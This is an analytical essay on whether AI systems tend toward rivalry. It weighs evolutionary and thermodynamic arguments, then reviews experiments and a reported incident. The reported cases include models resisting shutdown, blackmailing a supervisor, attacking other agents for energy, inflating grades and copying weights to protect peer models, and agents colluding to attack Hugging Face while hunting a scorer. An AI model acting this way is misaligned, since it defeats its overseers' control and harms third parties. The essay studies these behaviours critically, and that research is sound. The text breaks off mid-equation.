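Whether AI systems become rivals has so far depended on circumstances, such as what buyers pay for and how often testers make mistakes. Some writers think competition has a deeper cause that no change of circumstances could remove. They trace it to the origin of complex design, the physics of energy, or what anything must do to stay alive. If one of them is right, even a machine built on another planet would compete.

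### Where designers come from

A watch needs a watchmaker, who is more complicated than the watch. If the watchmaker was also designed, that designer needs explaining too, so the chain must begin with something that nobody designed. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in 1983 that only Darwinian selection could have started the chain. He called selection alone "in principle capable of doing the job of explaining the existence of adaptive complexity" (quoted in Lewens 2021, *Universal Darwinism*). According to *Universal Selection Theory*, he applied this argument to life elsewhere in the universe, saying we would have very good reasons to suspect that it too had evolved by natural selection.

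This is an argument by elimination, so it holds until somebody finds another process that can produce an eye without a designer. Lewens, a philosopher of science, tested it on cultural evolution and machine learning as well as biology. He concluded that adaptation has always required variation and selection at some point in the adapted system's history. Training may adjust a single neural network without making competing copies of it, but the engineers who wrote the training algorithm are products of natural selection.

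AI therefore has a Darwinian ancestry, as any machines built by aliens presumably would, but it doesn't follow that AI has Darwinian motives. Selection shaped chemists to leave descendants, yet chemists invented the contraceptive pill. Engineers with the same ancestry built the pacemaker, which doesn't compete with anyone. A designed thing's behavior depends on what its designers wanted and how well they built it, and people have many goals besides outcompeting others.

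Some designers do want to beat other people, and they build weapons such as missiles to do it. A machine might also acquire motives that its designers never chose, for example from human writing. But anyone who claims that this has happened needs evidence about the machine. The fact that its makers descend from competitive apes isn't enough, and it becomes even weaker evidence if machines start designing other machines.

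### Competing for energy

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann held that living things struggle above all for energy that can still do work. Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, built on this idea a theory of selection in which organisms that are better at capturing energy and using it to preserve their species become more common. He concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy through the living world as large as the constraints allow.

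An organism can capture more energy without taking any from others. Suppose two species each capture 50 units of sunlight. If one takes 10 units that used to reach the other, the total is still 100. If it instead starts using 10 units that used to fall on bare rock, the total rises to 110. Selection can favour either change, but only the second increases the total energy flow. The growth that Lotka described therefore depends more on using untapped energy than on taking it from competitors.

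His own example was farming. American farms at the time produced enough food for about 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest them twice a year, the same land would feed twice as many people, without more plants in the fields at any one time.

Selection can only act on the types of organism that appear, so Lotka wrote that it was "not lawful to infer immediately" that evolution maximises the flow of energy. But he thought suitable types would probably appear sooner or later. Where energy is limited, he expected the organisms that use it most efficiently to have the advantage.

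Some of Lotka's successors have made stronger claims. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics requires every organism to take in available energy, but it doesn't follow that the organism that takes in the most will leave the most descendants. Lizards, for example, use much less energy than mammals of the same size, yet they remain abundant. Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, defines fitness itself in terms of food energy and proposes that selection maximises "expansive energy", the part that goes into growth and reproduction. This links energy to fitness much more closely, but partly by definition.

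Machines, too, can capture energy without reproducing. A data centre can use as much electricity as a city, but it leads to another one only if someone spends the proceeds on building it. Lotka's principle would apply to AI systems only where capturing energy led to more copies of them.

Lotka's principle is also hard to turn into a law about entropy, the quantity physicists use to measure disorder. Annila and Salthe (2010), in *Physical foundations of evolutionary theory*, treat natural selection as part of the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy tends to increase. But Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, finds that Lotka's principle becomes a claim about entropy only under stringent extra conditions, and that those conditions determine whether it predicts maximum or minimum entropy production. Lotka's contemporary J. Johnstone argued that life slows the growth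 of entropy. Lotka was not convinced, reasoning that the first animals in a world of plants must have sped it up.

### The minimum cost of a copy

A film of a bacterium dividing would look absurd if someone played it backwards. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this one-way character to work out a minimum cost for copying. His starting point is a general result about any change from one observable condition to another. The average increase in total entropy is at least the logarithm of how much likelier the change is than its reverse:

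ΔS ≥ ln(probability of the change / probability of its reverse)

In a short time t, a replicator makes a copy with probability gt, where g is its growth rate. The new copy turns back into raw materials with probability δt, where δ is the decay rate. The t's cancel, which leaves

ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here ΔS is the total entropy change of the replicator and its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If growth is 100 times faster than decay, each replication must increase total entropy by at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Making growth 10,000 times faster than decay only doubles the minimum, to 9.2. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum is zero if growth and decay are equally fast.

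Heat released into the surroundings usually supplies much of this entropy, so the bound also sets a minimum on the heat a replicator releases. By England's reasoning, this minimum is higher for a more durable replicator that copies itself at the same speed. In a 2012 version of the paper, he considered an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. He calculated a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, while the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts for something like 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA that quickly.

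The formula sets a minimum but doesn't specify how a replicator meets it. Two bacteria could have the same growth and decay rates even if one lives on sugar that nothing else uses and the other kills and eats its neighbours. The formula would give both the same minimum, because it contains only the two rates and no information about where the raw materials came from. It therefore can't show that replicators must be aggressive.

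The formula also has problems as a statement about how much energy copying dissipates. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that δ must be the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the materials it came from. Dead bacteria break down into waste, not back into sugar and oxygen. This breakdown is a separate process from copying, and physics sets no general relation between the speeds of the two. The formula would still hold if true reversal were slower than ordinary breakdown, as England assumed, but in the right chemical conditions RNA can reverse at about a minute per letter, compared with about four years for ordinary breakdown.

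A replicator can't both grow and revert to its raw materials at fixed rates per copy. Kolchinsky shows that if it did, the minimum entropy produced in making one more copy in a population of n would be ln(g/δ) + ln n, where g is the growth rate and δ the decay rate. With growth 100 times faster than decay, that minimum is 4.6 for a single replicator and 18.4 for a population of a million, and it rises without limit as the population grows. But the copies are all alike, and the entropy produced in making one doesn't grow in this way. The figure of 4.6 therefore only illustrates the formula and isn't a minimum that real organisms have to meet.

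If one ignores these objections and uses the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum entropy of 7.6. England estimates that a dividing bacterium actually produces about 330 billion. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the standard fuel of cells, produces about 20. The more general relation between entropy and reversibility is better supported, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derives it again by a different method.

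### The "will of the universe"

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England and his colleagues made a more ambitious proposal about particles that a changing outside force keeps supplying with energy. An arrangement of particles that happens to absorb this energy may be able to cross a barrier into a new arrangement. If it then releases the energy as heat, it can't easily go back. Over time the particles may settle into arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from that force. Physicists call this dissipative adaptation, because it dissipates useful energy as waste heat. It does not require anything to copy itself.

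Dissipative adaptation became the scientific basis of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology and AI in particular. The movement's statement of principles, by Jezos and bayeslord (2022), is called *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation.
2. This shows that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available for work) and converts it into more entropy.
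3. Evolution is a special case of this tendency. Intelligence is a faster version, because it helps living things find resources.
4. Companies and states are like larger organisms that compete for resources, and markets direct resources to the useful ones.
5. Competition is better than central control at finding and using resources.
6. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

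The claim about the universe goes well beyond what England derived. His theory applies to things that get energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the Sun, and as far as anyone knows the universe has no such source. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on an internet forum, makes this point while accepting England's mathematics. In his equation, an outcome's likelihood depends on how much energy it dissipates, but also on how close it is to equilibrium, how easily it can reverse, and how consistent the dissipation is from one path to another. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) likewise says that among outcomes with similar energy levels that are similarly easy to reach, those with more reliable dissipation are more likely.

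Life may not even increase dissipation much. Sunlight that falls on a tree eventually becomes heat, and so does sunlight that falls on bare soil. The forum critique compares the Earth with lifeless Mercury. Mercury's radius is 0.38 times the Earth's and sunlight there is between 4.6 and 10.6 times as strong, so it receives between 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight in total. The critique adds that if the aim were simply to produce entropy, dropping matter into a black hole would produce more than living things could with the same matter.

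Other physicists doubt that dissipative adaptation explains much about life. *The world beyond physics* (2022) considers the idea elegant but leaves open whether it describes real organisms. It cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman's observation that a cell spends energy building its own boundary, whereas the rolling patterns in a heated fluid depend on an existing container. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) looks for an explanation of self-organisation in the theory of how patterns form rather than in a thermodynamic principle.

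Even if the universe did favour dissipation, the argument's step from capturing energy to competing for it would not follow. One company that burns a ton of coal releases as much heat as ten rivals that burn a tenth of a ton each. Similarly, a single AI in charge of every power station could dissipate as much energy as a thousand AIs fighting over them, or more if the fighting damaged the power stations.

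*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* tries to close this gap with Fisher's theorem, which relates how fast average fitness rises to how much fitness varies. The theorem explains why selection needs variation, but it doesn't show that more variation is always better. Selection can't improve a population in which everyone leaves three copies, yet that population is fitter than one in which half leave three and half leave one. The theorem also has nothing to do with energy. Markets may well be better than planners at finding uses for a new technology, but the case for that rests on economics.

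Jezos and bayeslord also say there is no need to worry about "zombie" superintelligences, which would be clever but unconscious, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic or evolutionary advantage over them. But England's equation has no term for consciousness, and unconscious processes such as forest fires dissipate energy very well. The idea of following the universe's will is also odd, because a tendency supposedly built into physics should not need a movement to support it. There is also the separate question of whether a natural tendency can justify a policy.

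### Having something at stake

Physics does support the more modest claim in *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) that active matter, "from bacteria to humans", must dissipate energy to thrive. A flame goes out without fuel, and an animal starves without food. Some philosophers and biologists think this dependence makes an organism an agent with goals of its own.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the way a cell keeps making its own parts "autopoiesis", or self-production. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism has to get the material for this from its surroundings, so they can be good or bad for it. Sims builds on both ideas in *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022), where he uses "self-concern" to mean a system's tendency to return, after a disturbance, to conditions in which it can keep itself going. The term doesn't imply self-awareness, and Sims attributes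 self-concern to bacteria.

Today's AI systems fall short of this standard. Sims imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. Its success matters to its designers but makes no difference to the machine. He thinks such tests reveal more about our intelligence than about the machine's. He wants engineers to try building machines with something like self-concern.

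The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle gives the same idea a mathematical form. It holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were keeping its "surprise" low. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability of what the system senses, given the kind of thing it is. If a person's temperature is normal 90% of the time, a normal reading has a surprise of about 0.1, and a reading with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. Organisms can't calculate surprise directly, so in Friston's theory they minimise a quantity called variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. This quantity is a measure of information, not the free energy that accelerationists want to capture.

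Someone who gets cold can reduce this kind of surprise equally well by putting on their own coat, stealing a neighbour's or sharing a blanket with the neighbour. The principle describes what the person has to achieve and leaves open whether anyone else loses by it.

Self-maintenance also requires far fewer resources than growth. Suppose a site supplies 1,000 kilowatts of electricity and each machine on it needs 10 to keep running. Fifty machines that only maintain themselves will leave half the supply unused indefinitely. If each machine instead copies itself once a year, there will be a hundred after one year, and they will use the entire supply. Any further copy would have to take power from an existing machine. Unlimited copying will exhaust any fixed supply in this way, while machines that only maintain themselves come into conflict when the supply falls short of their needs.

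A machine that maximized its chance of survival might still stockpile far more than it currently needed, for the same reasons as Omohundro's chess robot. Self-maintenance in organisms usually works differently. Sims describes it as staying within a range, and too much heat or water can kill an animal just as too little can. He also thinks it requires parts that support one another and, to some degree, share a fate. The cells of a body mostly live or die together, and if they competed freely, the body would not last long.

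If Sims is right, present AI systems have no goals that are really their own. They can still do harm without such goals, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face despite having no metabolism to protect. Engineers who followed Sims's advice would give machines a reason to compete that they may now lack, because a machine with self-concern would need electricity and spare parts for its own sake.

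### Whatever lasts

Another argument, which needs hardly any physics, is that things that are bad at lasting disappear, so the things we find must be good at lasting. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins treated Darwin's survival of the fittest as a special case of the "survival of the stable", in a passage that Storeboard's *Selfish Gene* quotes. If this is a universal law, one might expect every intelligence that lasts to have competed to survive.

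By itself, the law is close to a truism, because it is also true of granite. Mountains last because rock is hard, and cathedrals last because people repair them. Adult mayflies live for only a day or so, but mayflies as a group last because they reproduce. The free-energy principle has a similar weakness if it applies to everything that persists, since a stone also stays within a narrow range of conditions. To learn anything about rivalry, we would have to know how a particular thing lasts.

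Suppose there are 1,000 durable machines, of which 1% break each year, and one machine that copies itself, so that it and its copies double in number every year and never break. After ten years, about 904 durable machines and 1,024 copiers exist. The copiers are now the majority, although they have not harmed any durable machines. If the copies also varied and passed on their differences, they would meet Lewontin's conditions, and selection could shape them. Selection would favour taking from others only if that helped a machine leave more copies, which is likelier once space or electricity runs short.

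The truism is also a useful warning about which minds we are likely to come across. Suppose that 1,000 alien species have built machines that outlived them. The machines of 990 species stay at their home stars, and those of the other ten each spread to a million stars. An explorer who picked an inhabited star at random would then have a 99.99% chance of finding machines that spread, though 99% of the species had built machines that stayed at home. The explorer might wrongly conclude that intelligence always expands. Even the machines that spread might never have fought anyone, if the stars they reached were empty.

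## Motives learnt from human writing, and what tests of AI systems show

A language model did not evolve through natural selection, but it learns from the writing of humans, who did. To predict the next word of a quarrel, a ransom note or a job application, it has to learn something about what people want and how they try to get it. A model could therefore learn human rivalry without any selection among machines.

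Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, suggest that human writing is full of habits of thought that evolution refined, and that models absorb them as part of sensible behaviour. Later training makes some of these patterns more likely and others less likely. For example, a model normally answers politely because developers rewarded polite answers, but it can still write a bully's speech, and may do so in a situation that resembles a story about bullies.

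Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that nobody worries about Sora, a program that generates videos, trying to avoid being switched off. She thinks chatbots seem to want to survive only because they use language so well. Their fluency may explain why people are so quick to believe they want to survive, but chatbots could also have learnt from human writing to act as if they did.

### Three explanations of one refusal

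Suppose a model disables a script that would have shut it down. It may be imitating stories in which a character in a similar situation fights for its life. It may have a stable disposition to keep running, even in situations that don't resemble those stories. Or it may have reasoned that it can't finish its task if it is off, as instrumental convergence predicts.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If the model is imitating human writing, its behaviour should depend on details that change the story but not the stakes, such as whether someone calls the situation a game. If it has a stable disposition, the behaviour should survive such changes and appear even when the model has no task left to protect. If it is reasoning about how to finish its task, the behaviour should stop once the task is finished or the user makes clear that shutting down matters more than finishing.

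The explanations are also compatible. A model might reason carefully about how to achieve a goal while playing a character, and if training rewarded what the character did, the imitation could become a lasting disposition.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In one version, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each problem, and partway through they received notice that running it again would shut them down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

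An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

The interpretability team behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

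| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should run the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, but shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

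The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the team counted anything except running the command immediately as a failure. Often the model only tried to submit its answers early or save them.

Gemini's written reasoning helps explain the failures. In a third of the failures without a warning, it included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With a warning, this share rose to 89%. The warning prevented nearly all the failures without such speculation, which fell from about 62% of all runs to about 2%, but only just over half of those with it, which fell from 31% to 14%.

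The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a survival instinct. A model that wanted to keep existing should have objected most to being wiped, and even after finishing its maths. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. The team also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own, even in the same test.

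One reader objected that ambiguity did not explain the results. He argued that the models acted to stay on because it would help them finish their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed that reason. A member of the team replied that the results showed only a narrow, task-specific form of instrumental convergence and were no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader answered that he had been worried about the narrow form all along.

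The reader has the stronger argument about rivalry. Russell's coffee robot doesn't need a general love of existence to disable its off switch, but it does have a fixed goal, whereas these models mostly gave up the maths when plainly told to. Thorstad adds that finishing a maths test harms nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

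### Blackmail in the style of science fiction

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its model Claude read a fictional company's emails and learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* notes that models from many developers sometimes behaved this badly in the company's scenarios.

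Anthropic now traces the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that Claude most likely learnt the behaviour from science fiction. If so, Claude imitated the human idea of an ambitious machine more than human ambition itself. Pinker thinks that people who fear AI project alpha-male psychology onto it, and in this case Claude would have been trained on text containing that projection.

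The Next Web (2026) concludes that the test resembled a familiar plot and Claude simply continued the story. This reading is plausible, since the emails contained very little besides a deadline and a secret. But blackmail was also an effective way to avoid being shut down. A model imitating thrillers and a model planning competently would both have resorted to it, so the original scenario can't distinguish between them.

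According to The Jerusalem Post, models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real than when they took it for a test. This is harder to explain as pure play-acting, because someone improvising a scene should not need to believe in it. However, a model that suspects a test may behave better because training has rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

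Anthropic's attempts to remove the behaviour don't show where it came from either. In a post quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said that its later training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better. Examples of good behaviour were not enough to fix it, and teaching Claude why the bad behaviour was wrong worked best. Such teaching could work equally well against a habit learnt from novels and one learnt from being rewarded for finishing tasks. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one without the stories, and give both the emails.

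### Starving agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no task in most of their experiments. Each agent was a language model on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. In the prompt, the researchers listed what agents could do, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing others to take their energy, and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings".

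In the harshest test, two adjacent agents each had 20 units of energy, and there was no food anywhere. The table gives the proportion of trials with an attack and the proportion with any sharing. The second version added a sentence to the prompt telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacks | Sharing | Attacks in the "game" | Sharing in the "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
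| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

One attacker sent its victim the message "No hard feelings." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. GPT-4o became less aggressive when the situation was described as a game, and they argue that this should not have happened if it had only been playing a game.

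The drop could just as well be evidence of imitation. The added sentence did not change the energy, the food or the consequences of running out, so a stable drive to survive should have produced much the same behaviour in both versions. A model continuing a story, however, might well write a desperate castaway in one version and a friendly player in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both, which looks more like a disposition.

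However, the samples are too small to be reliable. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the sentence about a game had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. The table also does not support the claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

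In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route crossed poison that would soon kill the agent. They interpret this as self-preservation overriding a task, but an agent might also turn back because a dead agent can't collect treasure.

Comparing the two experiments weakens the case for a survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked a starving neighbour in half of its trials, yet walked into the poison every time it was told to fetch the treasure. If it had a drive to stay alive, that one instruction was enough to override it. More likely, the model did whatever seemed to fit each situation, and it had no instructions about what to do when it was starving.

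### Loyalty to a colleague

If models learn a desire to survive from people, they might learn loyalty too. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI system from shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to grade the other system's work, which the experimenters had designed to fail, and a failing grade meant the other system would be shut down. In another, the model had to clear files from a server that held the other system's weights. All eight models protected the other system in at least some scenarios, by inflating grades, changing the shutdown settings, behaving honestly only under supervision, or copying the weights to another server.

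Nobody had asked the models to protect a colleague. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the colleague from documents they read while working. Those documents rated past collaboration at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten. Models protected good colleagues more than bad ones, at rates of up to 99%. This looks like human reciprocity, but protecting a colleague rated 2.1 is hard to explain as a favour done in the hope of a return.

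The researchers offered several explanations, according to a second Fortune article (2026). The models might be copying human loyalty, might dislike harming other agents in general, or might have "something resembling AI solidarity". Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that the models could have applied their training not to cause harm too broadly, treating the deletion of a working AI system as harm.

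A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested the idea of solidarity by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. Across four models, the rates of protecting the AI and the human did not differ significantly. Losing a job isn't equivalent to being shut down, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the rates were equal. Still, the result is evidence against the fear Hendrycks raised that AI systems would favour their own kind over us, and it fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague much better.

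The replication confirmed that models protected good colleagues more in most scenarios, but the exact rates are unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model with its own unchanged software.

Extra experiments in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* make it less likely that models protect their peers as a calculated strategy. Smaller Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers more than larger ones did. Longer reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3, a 2026 model. If models were working out that allies are useful, more capable models and those given longer to reason should have protected peers more. In 99% of Kimi K2.5's misbehaving runs, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its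 instructions and gave a justification for going ahead, so simple confusion doesn't explain the behaviour either.

The replication also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of later training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points after the first stage, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 after the third. Over the same stages, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under supervision rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Training mostly changed which kinds of misbehaviour this model showed, so a developer who tested only for copied weights would have overestimated the improvement.

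### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

Contrived tests leave doubt about what a model would do outside a scripted scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had planned. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning.

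The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them, so they wanted to find out how it worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

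AI systems did this sorting, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check it in detail. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what drives a model. But the stated reasons match what the agents did and have little to do with survival or rank. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face seemed to have something that would help. They often acknowledged that getting it was outside their task and went ahead anyway. They resemble Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, which robs a bank to buy chess books.

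Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." The chess robot, by contrast, would not give up its own game so that other robots could win theirs. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no explicit trading of favours and noticed no agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing.

Some of these sacrifices were smaller than they look. Agents that thought the scorer would fail them anyway had little to lose, and one described its prospects as "maybe already near zero". Another pulled out after estimating that an experiment had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases. But others shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and at least one said explicitly that it was being altruistic.

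In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". A reader of her essay proposed a simpler account, in which a system tries very hard to complete its task and finds that communicating and hiding information are useful. This explains the attack well, but not why an agent would help others at the expense of its own task, unless it had come to treat the group's success as its own. It could have learnt to do so from human writing about teamwork or from some feature of its training, which the investigators did not examine.

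Most of the agents ran on the same model, and they cooperated without the history of selection that explains cooperation among Hamilton's clones. By helping one another, they did more damage to Hugging Face than any of them could have done alone.

The agents also had leaders. One agent, with an unusually large budget, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Its reasoning was about delegating work and avoiding duplicated effort, not about wanting to be in charge for its own sake. The volunteers ended their runs early, which a drive to stay switched on would have prevented.

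### Whether it was only an appearance

Boudry would deny that any of these systems deceived anyone or had goals of its own. He compares a chatbot that deceives to one that declares its undying love, which only appears to have romantic feelings. He regards a program's goals as narrow targets that depend on context and involve no sense of self or wish to survive.

Much of the evidence fits this. Behaviour in the maths tests, the grid and the emails changed with the instructions or the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ready to be wiped, as one would expect if it had a task but no self to protect. In the Quanta essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that a machine that really cared about existing would put that before its work, and would sometimes refuse a job because it was overheating. The agents that ended their own runs for the sake of a score put the task first.

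Boudry's main reason is that a deployed model, unlike the moth with false eyes on its wings, does not spread by deceiving. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

But a habit of deceiving would be stored in the parameters. If a model misleads an automatic scorer during training and gets a high score, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that behaviour more likely. The habit then persists because it worked, much as the moth's false eyes did. So even if Boudry is right that a running copy gains nothing by deceiving, the claim that nothing sustains deception may be wrong.

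He allows that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. Whether the deception is real or imitated hardly matters to the victim, and Hugging Face would have been no better off knowing that the agents were only imitating thieves. The difference matters a good deal for prediction, because an imitation may vanish when someone rewrites the prompt, whereas a disposition will recur in situations nobody is checking.

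### Which routes to rivalry the evidence supports

No single route accounts for all five sets of results.

| Evidence | Route it supports best | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during maths | Reasoning about means, tied to the task | The model may only have been unsure which instruction came first |
| Blackmail over emails | Imitation of stories about AI | Blackmail was also an effective means of staying on |
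| Starving agents | Imitation, with a possible disposition in Gemini 2.5 Pro | About six trials per condition |
| Protecting colleagues | A learnt disposition to avoid harming them | Rates vary with the model and the software |
| Hugging Face attack | Reasoning about means, plus a learnt readiness to help the group | The motives come from written reasoning, sorted by AI |

The evidence for a dominance motive is very weak. An agent that kills its neighbour for 20 units of energy is a rival, but it might have taken the energy from a tree if the grid had contained one.

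None of these experiments involved selection among machines, although selection could act on the traits they found. Companies will presumably keep training agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and OpenAI called the main model in the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model". If persistence sells, developers have a reason to strengthen the trait that made those agents look for a way around the scorer, even if they never reward a model for wanting to survive.

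## Whether intelligent agents could end or escape selection

A machine's first goals could come from human novels, a developer or a user's request, but their origin may not matter in the long run. If there are many minds and some spread faster than others, the descendants of the faster ones will eventually make up nearly all of the population. Unlike bacteria, an intelligent agent could foresee this and try to stop it.

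Suppose two lineages start out equal. The first puts all its surplus into growth and grows by 2% a period. The second spends a twentieth of its surplus on music and grows by 1.9%.

| Periods | Size of the first lineage relative to the second | Second lineage's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 5,000 | 135 times | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 18,000 times | 0.006% |

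The musical lineage has lost nothing in absolute terms. After 1,000 periods it is about 150 million times its original size and plays a great deal of music. It comes into danger when the two lineages run out of room, because the first has more resources to fight with.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worried that such competition could eliminate much of what people value. Even consciousness might disappear if unconscious minds could do the same work using fewer resources. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) called the general pattern a multipolar trap, in which one competitor gets ahead by giving up something they all value and the others must do the same or fall behind. He expects the trap to be worse for minds that can edit themselves, since they could delete a love of art that took up working time.

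This reasoning applies only to values that slow growth. People who enjoy one another's company often work well together, so friendship may make up for some of the growth it prevents. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if everything worth having did the same.

### Agents and their values

The table describes selection among agents. Whether it also describes selection among values depends on why the second lineage grows more slowly. If it grows slowly because it spends money on music, the love of music becomes rare. If both lineages love music equally but the second has worse engines, good engines spread and the love of music stays as common as before.

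Price's equation measures selection by the covariance between a value and the number of copies an agent leaves. If that covariance is zero, selection doesn't change what the survivors want, even if agents keep driving one another out of business. Agents might therefore protect their values from selection and remain rivals. Values can also spread without any agent disappearing, as when one company adopts another's ruthless habits, so agents' values might keep changing even after they stop fighting.

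### A race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what selection might do to a civilisation that spread through space. He imagined colonists sending out "seeds", probes that land near a star, build an economy from local materials and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first seed to land gets it. The colonists differ in what they want and tend to pass those wants on to their descendants. Slower lineages fall behind, so after enough generations everyone at the front is moving at the highest average speed a lineage can sustain.

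A simplified form of his equation shows how little this leaves for anything else. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A)

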